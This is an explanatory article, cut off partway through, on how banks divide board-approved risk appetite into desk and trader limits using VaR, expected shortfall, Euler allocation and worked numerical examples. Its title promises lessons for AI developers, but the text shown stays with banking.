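# How Banks Turn Risk Appetite into Desk and Trader Limits, and What AI Developers Could Take from It

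## What are the parts of a bank's limit hierarchy?

A large bank trades bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives through many separate groups of traders, and a bad enough position in any one of them can hurt the whole firm. Banks contain this danger with limits, which are ceilings on measured quantities such as the amount a portfolio could plausibly lose in a day. A bank sets limits for the firm, for its trading division, for each trading desk and often for each trader. (A trading desk is a defined group of traders or accounts that follows one business strategy under one risk management structure.) The limits at each level exist to keep the level above within its own, and the whole set is the bank's limit hierarchy. The board of directors sits at the top, with a statement of how much risk the bank will take. Companies that train the most capable AI models similarly need to connect what a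 board finds acceptable to what one team does on a given day, which banks have been trying to do for decades with mixed results.

### Capacity, appetite, limit, profile

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 governments. The Board wanted common definitions because banks and supervisors were using the same words for different things.

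Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can bear with its current resources before it breaks a constraint. These constraints include capital and liquidity rules, the bank's systems and expertise, and its obligations to depositors, shareholders and customers. A bank with ample capital but poor computer systems therefore has less capacity than its capital alone would allow. Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk the bank chooses to take within that capacity to pursue its business plan. Risk limits allocate that appetite to business lines, legal entities, categories of risk and concentrations. The risk profile is an assessment of the bank's actual exposures at one point in time.

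Suppose a bank could lose $10 billion before its capital fell below the regulatory minimum. This is its capacity. Its board states that the bank should lose no more than $4 billion in a severe recession, which is its appetite, and management gives the trading division a limit of $1 billion on its share of that loss. Risk managers estimate that the division's current positions would lose $600 million in such a recession, which is the division's profile. The division's utilisation, which is measured risk divided by the limit, is 60%. Utilisation above 100% is a breach, even if someone approved it.

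A board can get from the $4 billion to the $1 billion only if it has stated its appetite in a form that can be divided among business lines. The Financial Stability Board therefore asks for measures of loss that a bank can break down by business line and add up again. It also asks for written statements on risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputation and misconduct, with boundaries or indicators so that they can be monitored. The allocation can also change. If one business line finds an opportunity that requires a higher limit, the bank can stay within the same total by reducing risk elsewhere or transferring unused limit from another line.

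### One chain, from the board to a position

Bräuning, Du and Stein (2026) describe the upper part of the chain in *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks*. The bank assigns capital to its trading unit, which divides its allowance among asset classes. Each class's share is then divided among desks. The paper distinguishes seven asset classes: government bonds, corporate bonds, municipal bonds, asset-backed securities, equities, foreign exchange and commodities. Its data, which American regulators collect, cover 1,114 market-making desks at 16 banks between 2016 and 2023, or roughly 70 desks per bank over the whole period.

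The government bond branch includes desks that deal in US Treasury securities. Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, studied 18 such desks at 10 large banks. The average desk had a $12.2 million limit on its value at risk, a measure of plausible one-day loss, and used $4.2 million of it. Its positions totaled $26.7 billion, counting both the securities it owned and those it had sold short. Value at risk was so much smaller than total positions because Treasury prices move little in a normal day and because the measure offsets short positions against long ones.

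There is less evidence about limits below the desk level, because the regulatory reports stop there. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a manual for bank examiners dated February 1998, recommends that banks set limits for individual traders as well as business units. It also notes that some banks do this informally and give the head trader considerable discretion over how to divide the limits. One trader on the Treasury desk might be allowed to lose up to $100,000 for each basis point (hundredth of a percentage point) by which interest rates rise. If she buys $100 million of ten-year notes, whose price falls by about 8% for each percentage point rise in yields, she uses about $80,000 of that limit. The board's statement about a severe recession therefore constrains a single purchase, through a limit expressed in dollars per basis point.

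### Why a bank limits its own traders

Traders commonly receive a share of the profits they make, and nobody expects them to repay a large loss. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for desk limits. Suppose a trader receives 10% of any profit, bears none of any loss, and is offered a bet with equal chances of gaining $10 million and losing $12 million. On average, the bank loses $1 million before paying her bonus, and she gains $500,000. If she makes the bet ten times larger, both figures grow tenfold. She may lose her job if the bet fails, but that penalty does not grow with the size of the loss.

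A limit changes her problem in a way that the same economists work out formally. Let *W* be the value of her portfolio tomorrow and *σ* its standard deviation. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, value at risk equals *zσ*, where *z* is about 2.33 for a probability of 99%. A ceiling *L* on value at risk is then a ceiling of *L/z* on *σ*. A trader who cares only about expected profit, but must respect that ceiling, in effect maximises

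E[*W*] − (*γ*/2)*σ*²

plus a constant. This is also what an investor with a personal dislike of risk maximises, with *γ* as the strength of the dislike. Here *γ* stands for the cost of the limit. It is zero while she has room to spare and positive once the limit binds. The bank has thereby made a risk-neutral trader behave like a cautious one without changing her character or her contract. The result leans on the normal distribution, though. What she learns to avoid is variance, and a trade that loses a fortune once in several years may add little measured variance in an ordinary month.

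Li and colleagues point out that a trader's limit works only if she cannot easily have it raised and is penalized for exceeding it. They take this incentive argument from older contract theory and do not test it. The argument seems sound but is probably incomplete. Even an entirely loyal trader would need a limit, because she cannot see what the other desks hold, and a position that is prudent on its own may be too risky for the bank if several desks hold similar ones.

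### What the limits measure

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed over a stated period, with a stated probability. If a desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $4.2 million, it is expected to lose less than $4.2 million on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day the loss will probably be larger, but VaR does not measure how much larger.

This matters most for a desk that sells protection against rare events. Suppose it earns a little on 199 days in 200 and loses $100 million on the other. The chance of a loss is 0.5%, and 99% VaR disregards the worst 1% of outcomes, so it shows no loss. Expected shortfall includes the loss because it is the average loss in the worst cases beyond a stated probability. Half of the worst 1% of days bring the $100 million loss and half bring roughly nothing, so the expected shortfall is about $50 million.

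The table lists the common kinds of limit, with invented figures for a single bond desk. A credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays compared with a government.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | One-day 99% VaR of at most $12 million | How bad the worst 1% of days are |
| Expected shortfall | Average loss on the worst 2.5% of days of at most $14 million | Events with no trace in the data behind the estimate |
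| DV01 (loss per basis point of interest rates) | At most $500,000 | Rates of different maturities moving by different amounts |
| CS01 (loss per basis point of credit spreads) | At most $200,000 | A borrower's sudden default |
| Stress loss | At most $60 million if all yields rise by one percentage point | Any scenario that nobody thought to write down |
| Position size | At most $2 billion of corporate bonds | How sensitive the price of each bond is |
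| Concentration | At most 10% of holdings from one issuer | Separate issuers that fall together |
| Stop-loss | Hedge or sell after losing $5 million in a month | Danger in a position that is still making money |

No single type of limit is enough on its own. A limit on position size treats $100 million of two-year notes and $100 million of ten-year notes alike, although the ten-year notes lose about four times as much when yields rise equally. A DV01 limit accounts for that difference, but a desk that owns ten-year notes and shorts a larger amount of two-year notes can report a DV01 of zero and still lose money if long-term rates rise while short-term rates stay the same. The sensitivity of options also changes as prices move, and the Federal Reserve asks for separate limits on that change and on the effect of volatility. Stop-losses apply only after a loss has begun, and they cap further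 losses only if somebody will buy what the desk needs to sell.

VaR combines many of these exposures, but it relies on assumptions about how markets move together and how quickly a desk can exit its positions. Such assumptions can fail, as in the Federal Reserve's example of 1992 and 1993, when the usual close relation between the dollar's movements and those of European currencies broke down. Stress limits exist for such occasions. They require a bank to know roughly how much it would lose in the worst case anyone can imagine and what it would do about it, but not to keep every position small enough to survive that case.

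When a bank uses several limits together, a trader who finds a gap in one will often run into another. Each additional limit costs money to monitor, though, and the Financial Stability Board asks banks to weigh that cost against completeness. If a limit is very large, a position can grow a great deal before any senior manager hears of it, but traders stop taking a limit seriously if they exceed it every week. A hard limit is one that traders may not exceed, or that a system enforces by blocking the trade. A soft limit triggers a warning, a review or a request for approval. Some banks, for example, set an advisory threshold at 75% of the full limit.

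A single hierarchy from board to desk would be hard to build out of DV01s and position sizes, because these do not add up across markets. A bond desk's loss per basis point and a currency desk's holding of yen have no common unit. In the 1990s, VaR gave banks one, the dollar loss at a given probability, which they could calculate for any portfolio whose price changes they could model. VaR also accounted for positions that offset each other, so a bank could express the risk of everything it held as one figure. By 1998 the Federal Reserve described it as the most common way for trading institutions to summarise market risk, and some banks were using it to allocate capital to divisions and judge their returns. In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, Jorion (2007) later called the period a revolution in financial risk management, and also noted the worry that banks with similar VaR systems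 would start to trade alike.

### Who proposes, approves, monitors and audits

The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draw up the risk appetite together, with contributions from the business lines, and the board approves it, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommends. The FSB found that at some institutions senior managers approved the risk appetite statement and the board merely took note. It also found that directors who had to approve the statement tended to understand it better. After the board approves the appetite, the same three officers turn it into limits for business lines and legal entities.

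The head of the business is the first person responsible for staying within a limit, and must track how much of the limit is in use and report any breach promptly. The risk function, whose staff set, monitor and enforce limits independently of the traders, measures the same exposures separately. Its independence depends partly on reporting lines and pay. The Federal Reserve tells its examiners to check both, and to assess whether risk staff have enough standing in the bank to question a trader's decision. Risk managers send a report of positions, limits and excesses to senior managers, who sign and return it. A trader who wants to exceed a limit must first get permission from a senior manager outside the trading area.

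Internal auditors come last and set no limits. They test whether the others found, reported and escalated breaches, and they recalculate some of the summary risk figures from the underlying positions to check whether management is getting the right numbers.

The lower layers of this structure are older than the top. Examiners were already reviewing traders' limits in 1998, while written appetite statements of the kind described here spread mainly after the 2008 financial crisis, and banks had trouble connecting the two. IACPM/PwC's *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014) reports a survey of 78 banks, insurers and development banks by an association of credit portfolio managers and an accounting firm. In it, 60% of respondents called their framework leading or highly developed at the enterprise level, but 60% called it less than adequate for lower-level business lines. The institutions graded themselves,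 and the business lines included credit cards and mortgages as well as trading, so the figures are at best a rough guide to trading desks. The most common difficulty, named by 68%, was the mechanism for allocating risk appetite downwards. Respondents were unsure how many levels to go down, in what order, with which measures and by what method.

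## How is a firm-wide risk budget divided among desks?

Risk capital is the amount a bank needs to cover losses up to a stated degree of rarity. According to *Building a Coherent Risk Measurement and Capital Optimisation Model for Financial Firms* (Shepheard-Walwyn and Litterman, 1998), banks allocate it to business areas because they cannot tell how much capital a swap ties up from its initial cost, as a manufacturer can with a machine. A swap may need no money at the start and still lose millions. Allocating risk capital puts an internal price on that risk. To turn the capital into a limit on one trader, a bank converts the annual amount into a daily one, divides it among desks whose results partly offset each other, and restates each trader's portion in terms she can check before she trades.

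### From a year's capital to a day's limit

Suppose a board gives its trading division $2.1 billion of risk capital, to cover the loss in all but the worst year in a thousand. That is a VaR at 99.9% over a year of 250 trading days, whereas desks work with VaR at 99% over one day. If results follow a normal distribution around zero, the worst year in a thousand begins at 3.09 standard deviations, so one standard deviation of the annual result is about $680 million. If each day's result is also independent of the day before, variances add from day to day. A year then has 250 times the variance of a day and √250, or 15.8, times its standard deviation. One day's standard deviation comes to $43 million, and multiplying by 2.33 for a probability of 99% gives the limit:

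daily VaR limit = $2.1 billion × 2.33 / (3.09 × √250) ≈ $100 million

The conversion also assumes that the division uses its whole limit every day. If it cuts positions after a bad month and can find buyers, its loss over a year will tend to be smaller than the formula implies. The formula can also understate losses. If the correlation between one day's result and the next is 0.1, the annual standard deviation is about 11% larger, and the right daily limit is nearer $90 million. Large losses may also be more common than the normal distribution predicts. Shepheard-Walwyn and Litterman describe the stock market crash of 1987 as a 27-standard-deviation event, which no VaR model would have covered. They accept statistical measures for pricing risk, but want banks to add scenarios of extreme loss when deciding how much capital to hold.

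The desk end of the conversion is also easier to check than the firm-wide end. A desk that uses its full limit should lose more than its daily 99% VaR on two or three days a year, so a bad model shows up fairly soon. Nobody can observe whether a bank survives 999 years in 1,000. The $100 million works as a common unit for dividing risk, but it is weak evidence that $2.1 billion is enough.

### Standalone, incremental and Euler shares

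The division has two desks. Desk A has a standalone VaR limit of $60 million and desk B has one of $80 million. Standalone VaR ignores the rest of the bank. The desks' results are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If both desks use their full limits, the bank's VaR is √(60² + 80²) = $100 million, which equals the budget. The two limits sum to $140 million, and the $40 million excess over the budget is the diversification credit. There are three common ways to attribute the bank's risk to each desk.

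| Measure | Desk A | Desk B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone VaR | $60m | $80m | $140m |
| Incremental VaR | $20m | $40m | $60m |
| Euler contribution | $36m | $64m | $100m |

A desk's incremental VaR is how much the bank's VaR would fall if the desk closed. Without desk A, the bank's VaR would fall from $100 million to B's $80 million, so A's share is $20 million. Without B, it would fall to A's $60 million, so B's share is $40 million. These shares leave $40 million of the bank's VaR unassigned, because the calculation treats each desk as the last one added and so deducts the full benefit of the desks offsetting each other from both shares.

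The Euler contribution, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician, comes from a small change in a desk's size. If desk A's positions grow by 1%, the bank's VaR rises by about $0.36 million. Multiplying by 100 gives A's share, $36 million. The same calculation for desk B gives $64 million. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out the general formula. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be the desks' results, *X* their sum, and *ρ*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) the risk of the bank when it multiplies the size of each desk *i* by *u*ᵢ. Desk *i*'s Euler contribution is

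∂*ρ*/∂*u*ᵢ, at *u*₁ = … = *u*ₙ = 1

If results are normally distributed with mean zero, VaR is *zσ* and this becomes *z* × cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*)/*σ*(*X*). When a desk is uncorrelated with the other desks, its covariance with the bank equals its variance, so its contribution is its standalone VaR squared, divided by the bank's VaR. That gives 60²/100 = 36 and 80²/100 = 64.

The desks' contributions add up to the bank's VaR because VaR grows in proportion to the positions. If every desk grows by 1%, the bank's VaR also rises by 1%, or $1 million. That increase must equal the sum of what each desk's growth adds separately, $0.36 million and $0.64 million. Under Euler's theorem, the contributions sum to the total only if the risk measure doubles when every position doubles, a property called homogeneity of degree one. VaR and expected shortfall, as banks usually calculate them, both have this property.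 A measure that included the cost of selling might not, because a position twice as large can cost more than twice as much to sell.

A desk's Euler contribution to VaR is also its average loss on days when the bank loses exactly its VaR. On days when the bank loses $100 million, desk A loses $36 million on average and desk B $64 million. These contributions are hard to estimate because two years of trading contain only about five days with losses beyond the 99% mark, and an average over so few days depends heavily on each one. Tasche cites Yamai and Yoshiba, who found such estimates very volatile for both VaR and expected shortfall.

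Euler shares are the same whether a bank divides the total level by level down a hierarchy or directly among the smallest parts. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) gives the argument in the case of expected shortfall, for a bank that divides capital among business units and then among types of loss within each unit. Suppose desk A consists of two uncorrelated traders with standalone VaRs of $36 million and $48 million, which combine to $60 million. Their Euler contributions to the bank's VaR are about $13 million and $23 million, which sum to the desk's contribution of $36 million.

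Standalone limits of $60 million for desk A and $80 million for desk B would use the full budget. The Euler figures of $36 million and $64 million are the desks' shares of the resulting risk, and are useful for charging each desk for the capital it uses. Setting them as standalone limits would be a mistake because it would count the diversification credit twice. The bank's VaR would then be only $73 million when both desks fully used their limits.

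### Fairness and performance

Denault, whose 2001 work Tasche cites, derived the Euler rule from game theory by treating the desks as players who share a joint cost. He set three conditions for a fair division, besides the shares adding up to the total. No desk or group of desks should get a larger share than it would have on its own, which is called "no undercut". Two desks that add the same risk to every possible group of others should get equal shares. If a desk adds riskless cash, its share should fall by exactly that amount.

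In the example, allocating $70 million to A and $30 million to B gives the correct total, but A's share exceeds its standalone $60 million, so A would be better off outside the bank. The Euler shares avoid this problem, since A's $36 million is below its standalone $60 million and B's $64 million is below its standalone $80 million. Whether Euler shares always avoid it depends on the risk measure. *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations and the gradient allocation principle* links this "no undercut" condition for Euler shares to subadditivity, the property that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall has that property, but VaR does not always have it.

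Even with a well-behaved risk measure, no allocation rule can always satisfy three demands together, as Csóka and Pintér (2014) proved in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*. The shares must add up to the firm's total risk without assigning any group of desks more than its standalone risk, desks that add equal risk must get equal shares, and a desk's share must never fall when it starts adding more risk to every group. Each demand sounds reasonable to a desk head, so a bank will sometimes face a justified complaint that no formula can remove. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) also notes that Euler shares of expected shortfall can be negative when desks hedge each other.

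Tasche's argument for the Euler rule concerns performance rather than fairness. A desk's return here is its expected profit divided by its share of risk capital. A useful rule should guarantee that if a desk's return is above the bank's, expanding that desk slightly raises the bank's return. Tasche proved that, for a smooth risk measure, only the Euler rule guarantees this whatever the desks' expected profits are.

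Banks can instead scale incremental shares so that they add up, here from 20 and 40 to 33.3 and 66.7, but the scaled shares can misidentify which desks should expand. Suppose the bank earns $210 million a year on its $2.1 billion of capital, a return of 10%, with $73.5 million from A and $136.5 million from B. Scaled incremental shares assign A a third of the capital, or $700 million. A's return is then 10.5%, above the bank's 10%, which suggests that A should expand. Under Euler shares, A is assigned 36%, or $756 million, and its return of 9.7% is a reason to shrink it. If A expands by 10% and its profit grows in proportion, the bank's VaR rises to $103.7 million and its return falls slightly, to 9.98%, so the Euler shares gave the right signal.

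Errors in the profit forecasts could easily matter more. *Risk adjusted performance measurement and capital allocation for trading desks within banks* (Ploegmakers, Schweitzer and Tourani Rad, 2000) compared required and actual returns on risk capital in five product classes at several branches of an international bank, and found considerable differences over six months. Skill or better trading terms may explain some of the gap, but six months is very short. With the numbers above, desk A's expected profit over half a year is about $37 million, with a standard deviation of about $290 million. A bank that moved limits towards the desks that did best in the last half-year would mostly be responding to luck.

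### What the budget should reward

The Euler rule measures the effect of small changes in a desk's size, so it can mislead a bank deciding whether to close a desk. Suppose desk A earns $50 million a year and the bank requires a 10% return on capital. Closing A would cut the bank's VaR by only $20 million and release $420 million of capital. The bank would give up $50 million a year to save $42 million, the required return on that capital, even though A earns only 6.6% on its Euler share of $756 million. If A's profit is proportional to its size, the bank does best by shrinking A to a little under 60% of its present size.

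Merton and Perold (1993), in *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms*, gave an early theory of risk capital for firms that trade or lend on their own account. *A New Approach to Optimal Capital Allocation for RORAC Maximization in Banks* summarises their finding that allocating all of a firm's risk capital can distort the profitability of individual businesses. The decision about desk A is an example. In their view, a bank deciding whether to enter or leave a business should count the capital that the decision adds or releases, even if this leaves some of the total unallocated. Perold (2005), in *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms*, turned this into a rule for valuing projects. The bank discounts a project's cash flows at market rates, then subtracts a cost of capital that reflects the project's marginal contribution to firm-wide risk.

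In *A Theory of Risk Capital*, by contrast, Erel, Myers and Read (2013) derive a full and unique allocation. They measure a bank's credit quality as the value of its option to default divided by the default-free value of its debts. Each business then needs enough capital to keep that ratio constant as the business grows. Their method applies to small changes in existing businesses, while Merton and Perold consider decisions about whole businesses, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A bank that sets desk limits every year mostly needs the analysis of small changes.

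Banks usually express the reward as RAROC, or risk-adjusted return on capital. Froot and Stein (1998), in *A New Approach to Capital Budgeting for Financial Institutions*, objected that nobody had derived it from the interests of shareholders. It left open whether the capital charge should depend on an investment's total volatility or on its covariance with the rest of the bank, and what the capital should cost. In their model, a bank dislikes risk because a large loss would force it to raise money at short notice on bad terms. It should hedge every risk that it can sell at a fair price, and charge for the rest. The required return on a new investment *N* is

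*k* = *r* + *β*ᴹ(*r*ᴹ − *r*) + *β*ᴾ*Z*

where *r* is the riskless rate, *r*ᴹ the expected return on the whole market and *β*ᴹ the investment's exposure to the market. The last term is new. *β*ᴾ is the covariance between the unhedgeable part of the investment and the unhedgeable part of the bank's existing portfolio, divided by the variance of the latter. *Z* is the bank's price for unhedged risk, which falls towards zero as its capital grows very large.

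With a riskless rate of 4%, a market charge of 2% and *Z* at 10%, an investment with a *β*ᴾ of 0.3 must return 9%. A bank whose portfolio has no covariance with the same investment could accept 6%. In Froot and Stein's example of a currency swap, the bank can pass on the currency risk, so its own holdings should not affect how it prices that risk. It cannot easily pass on the risk that the customer defaults, and should bid less aggressively if it already has many similar customers. Like the Euler formula, the model includes a charge for covariance with the bank's portfolio, but only for risk that cannot be hedged. This implies a small charge for a US Treasuries desk, but leaves unexplained why a bank should carry much hedgeable risk overnight.

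Stoughton and Zechner built partly on this work. According to Straßberger's *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions* (2006), their 1999 paper looked for ways to allocate capital to autonomous divisions to maximise shareholder value. Their measures also relate profit to risk capital. In later work they stressed that banks can borrow almost continuously but raise new share capital only rarely. Total capital is therefore close to fixed over the life of a typical limit, so one desk can have more only if another has less.

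A high return on risk capital can still be misleading. Milne and Onorato (2007) found that correlation and skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, substantially change the return an investment should earn, and concluded that RAROC is a poor guide to whether an investment creates value. For example, a bank that allocated its risk budget by return per unit of VaR would keep enlarging a desk that sells protection against rare events.

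VaR may also be only one of several scarce resources. *Bank Capital Allocation under Multiple Constraints* (Goel, Lewrick and Tarashev, 2017) models a bank that lends and makes markets under a VaR constraint and a leverage constraint, which limits size however safe the assets look. A Treasury desk with tens of billions of dollars in bonds and a few million of VaR may therefore use little of the bank's VaR limit but much of its leverage limit. The modelled bank does best when the last increment of capital earns the same profit in either unit, after accounting for both constraints. When a constraint tightens, the bank moves capital to whichever unit can restore its profitability with less downsizing. In a version calibrated to large US banks, an increase in credit risk shrank lending and expanded market-making.

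Straßberger brought the argument inside the trading division. He took the division's risk capital *C* as given and looked for the best limits on the portfolios below it. For two desks whose results have correlation *r*, every pair of limits that satisfies

*C*₁² + *C*₂² + 2*rC*₁*C*₂ = *C*²

uses the budget exactly. At zero correlation and a budget of $100 million, the pair 60 and 80 works, but so do 28 and 96, or about 71 and 71. Straßberger chose the pair with the highest risk-adjusted profit relative to total risk capital, assuming that each desk's extra profit declines as its limit grows. At 60 and 80, another dollar of limit for A adds 60 cents to the bank's VaR and another dollar for B adds 80 cents. The pair is therefore optimal only if B's last dollar of limit earns a third more than A's. If both earned the same, the bank should move some of B's limit to A.

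Straßberger required four things of a limit system. The division must never exceed its total, and if every desk complies with its limit, every level above must comply too. Each desk's limit must apply whatever the other desks do, and the bank must distribute all the capital. He concluded that a bank cannot guarantee that the division stays within its total and also distribute all of it, because nobody knows the future correlation between desks. If the correlation is higher than the bank assumed and the desks use their limits, the division exceeds its total. If the bank assumes perfect correlation, it can hand out only $100 million in limits, say 43 and 57. If the desks' results are in fact uncorrelated, using those limits in full produces a VaR of only $71 million. Straßberger offered this as an explanation for why trading divisions often leave much of their capital unused. It is plausible,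 but desks may also leave room for customer orders that never arrive.

### From a desk's VaR to a trader's limit

VaR takes time to recalculate, so banks often give traders limits on sensitivities as well, which they can check during the day. Suppose a government bond trader on desk B has a VaR limit of $10 million, and the yields of her bonds move with a daily standard deviation of 6 basis points. A rise that occurs on only one day in 100 is 2.33 × 6, or about 14 basis points. Her loss from such a rise is 14 times her DV01:

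DV01 limit = $10 million / (2.33 × 6) ≈ $715,000

That allows her about $890 million of ten-year notes, at $80,000 for each $100 million.

The conversion assumes a daily volatility of 6 basis points. If volatility doubles to 12, a DV01 of $715,000 corresponds to a VaR of $20 million, which puts the trader at twice her VaR limit even though her position hasn't changed. A bank that recalculates the DV01 limit every day would then halve it to about $358,000, and she might have to sell in a falling market. Recalculating once a quarter avoids this, but lets VaR rise above the amount the bank allocated. A trader who deals in several maturities also needs a DV01 limit for each, or at least an additional limit on bets that their yields will move apart.

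How many such traders desk B can employ depends on how similar their positions are. Eight traders with $10 million each use up its $80 million if they all hold the same bonds, but it would take 64 if their results were uncorrelated.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Straßberger's model takes a total set from above and finds the optimal split, assuming every desk's profit function is known. In practice, headquarters knows much less than desk heads about which trades will be available next year. A bank can instead ask each desk to propose a limit based on its business plan, then combine the requests. Suppose A asks for $90 million and B for $120 million, which together would give a bank VaR of $150 million. Cutting both requests by a third, to $60 million and $80 million, brings the bank's VaR back to its $100 million budget. But desk heads who expect this cut will ask for 50% more than they need.

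The same bargaining affects the return each desk must earn on its risk. Froot and Stein's formula implies a different required return for each desk. Straßberger reports the main objection, that managers will spend their time fighting for a low rate and misstating the risks ahead. A uniform rate is less accurate but gives them less to fight over. He also mentions a proposal to penalise desks for unused limits, which would discourage padded requests but presumably also encourage traders to take positions just to keep their limits.

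Straßberger considers two ways of using idle capital. Traders could buy and sell unused limits on an internal market, which would draw on what they know about their own opportunities. He doubts that this market would be efficient, since the participants have unequal information, and the unknown correlations would be hard to build into the price. Alternatively, a "super trader" at the top of the division could take positions with the unused amount, or take offsetting positions if the total came under threat. However, these positions would change the correlations used in the calculation.

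The Euler rule is also less useful when desks make their own trading decisions, a criticism that Tasche attributes to Schwaiger. If desk B doubles its standalone VaR to $160 million, the bank's VaR rises to $171 million and A's Euler contribution falls from $36 million to $21 million, although A has not traded. The head of desk A cannot manage a number that changes with another desk's decisions. A standalone limit avoids this problem, but only because the risk function has already made an assumption about the other desks. That assumption and the total have to be set centrally, since no desk can see either. Desks can help by estimating what they would earn with a slightly larger or smaller limit, but the risk function has to discount these estimates because the desks have a stake in the result.

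## How can every desk be within its limit while the bank exceeds its own?

A bank that gives two desks standalone limits of $60 million and $80 million under a total limit of $100 million has allocated $40 million more than its own limit. This is normal, because the bank expects the desks' results to partly offset each other and expects that the desks will rarely all use their limits in full. If it is wrong about either, it can exceed its own limit while every desk complies.

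### When over-allocation is safe

Suppose a bank has a VaR limit of $100 million and ten desks with limits of $30 million each, or $300 million in all. If the desks' results are normally distributed and uncorrelated, and every desk uses its full limit, the bank's VaR is $30 million × √10, or about $95 million. If every pair of desks instead has a correlation of 0.1, the bank's VaR is about $131 million, because the small correlations across all 45 pairs add to the total risk.

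The unused part of each desk's limit gives the bank some protection. In Bräuning and colleagues' data, the median desk used about a quarter of its VaR limit. If all ten desks did the same, the bank's VaR would be at most $75 million, even if their results were perfectly correlated. That margin disappears if many desks use more of their limits at the same time. If every desk used two-thirds of its limit and the correlation between their results were 0.5, the bank's VaR would be $148 million.

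Over-allocation is safe only if the bank stays within its limit for every combination of positions that the desks are free to take. Let *C* be the bank's limit, *L*ᵢ the limit of desk *i*, *u*ᵢ its utilisation and *ρ*ᵢⱼ the correlation between desks *i* and *j*. With normally distributed results, the condition is

√(Σᵢ Σⱼ *ρ*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*L*ᵢ *u*ⱼ*L*ⱼ) ≤ *C*

for every utilisation between 0 and 1 and every set of correlations that could arise. The correlations are the hard part. Straßberger points out that they depend on traders' decisions as well as on markets. A bond desk and a currency desk might be uncorrelated in March and both be betting on a cut in US interest rates in April, without either needing a larger limit. A risk manager who sets limits in January can estimate how bonds and currencies move together, but has to guess which ones the traders will own.

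### A desk that cuts its risk

Now suppose that desk A, with a VaR of $60 million, owns government bonds, and desk B, with a VaR of $80 million, owns shares. The bonds have tended to gain when shares fall, and the correlation between the desks' results is −0.6. The bank's VaR is

√(60² + 80² − 2 × 0.6 × 60 × 80) ≈ $65 million

which is within its limit of $70 million. Desk A then sells all its bonds. Its own VaR falls to zero, but the bank's VaR rises to $80 million. The bank has exceeded its limit because a desk reduced its risk.

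If A shrinks all its positions in proportion, the bank's VaR first falls slightly, to $64 million when A's VaR is $48 million. It then rises, and passes $70 million when A's VaR drops below about $20 million. A's Euler contribution does not show this later rise because it measures the effect of a small change. It is $11 million at the start, which makes A look like a modest source of risk. If A might close, the relevant figure is its incremental VaR, which is −$15 million.

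Neither desk head has broken a rule. If B cut its VaR to $70 million, the bank would be back within its limit, but B hasn't traded. The bank could forbid A to sell, but A's limit would then depend on what B holds, and Straßberger wanted each desk's limit to apply regardless of what the other desks do.

Desk A could also reverse its position. If it sells bonds short up to its full limit, the correlation becomes +0.6 and the bank's VaR is $126 million. A VaR limit restricts the size of A's position but not its direction, so the bank can't count on the limit to preserve the offset.

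### Rare losses and subadditivity

The bank's VaR can exceed the sum of the desks' standalone VaRs, unless results are normally distributed. Suppose two desks each hold a position that has a 0.7% chance of losing $100 million in a day and otherwise loses nothing, and the two losses are independent. Each desk loses nothing on more than 99% of days, so its 99% VaR is zero and it would comply with a VaR limit of even one dollar. The chance that at least one desk loses is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%, so the bank's 99% VaR is $100 million.

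VaR fails here because it is not always subadditive. A subadditive measure satisfies, for any two portfolios *X* and *Y*,

*ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*)

where *ρ* now stands for the risk measure. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper that proposes the measure of that name as a replacement for VaR, describes this as the key test of whether a portfolio's measured risk is consistent with that of its parts. VaR passes the test for normal distributions because it is then a multiple of the standard deviation, which is itself subadditive.

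*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives an example of two bonds, at most one of which can default. Each has a 95% VaR of 8.9, but a portfolio of both has a VaR of 27.8, so an investor trying to minimise VaR would put everything into one bond. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* shows that combined VaR can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs when losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, under which extreme losses are much more common than under a normal one. It notes that this could be an incentive to split a large firm in two. The head of a trading desk could have the same incentive, because a desk that holds both of the $100 million positions reports a VaR of $100 million, while two desks with one position each report zero.

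Expected shortfall avoids this. It is $70 million for each desk, which adds up to $140 million. For the bank, it is about $100.5 million, because exactly one desk loses on nearly all of the worst 1% of days.

A bank's average loss over its worst 1% of outcomes is always the sum of its desks' average losses over those same outcomes. Each desk's average loss over them cannot exceed its average over its own worst 1%, which is by definition the set with the highest average loss for that desk. In this example, each desk loses about $50 million on average over the bank's worst 1% and $70 million over its own.

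The proof requires the average to cover exactly the worst 1% of outcomes. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* warns that a simpler definition, the average of all losses at least as large as VaR, can fail when losses come in jumps. In the example, each desk has a VaR of zero, so this average covers every day and is only $0.7 million. For the two desks together, it is $100.4 million.

Expected shortfall therefore guarantees that the bank is within its limit if every desk is within its own and the desk limits sum to no more than the bank's. The guarantee does not cover over-allocation, where the desk limits sum to more than the bank's. Using expected shortfall instead of VaR also doesn't change what happens when desk A sells its bonds, because for normally distributed results both measures are multiples of the standard deviation.

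### Desks and legal entities

A large bank is a group of separate companies, and one desk may record its trades in several of them. Limits apply to these legal entities as well as to desks, so the same positions count towards two sets of limits. The table shows invented DV01s in thousands of dollars, where a negative figure means the position gains value when rates rise.

| | London company | New York company | Desk total |
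|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | 400 | −350 | 50 |
| Desk B | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Company total | 500 | −200 | 300 |

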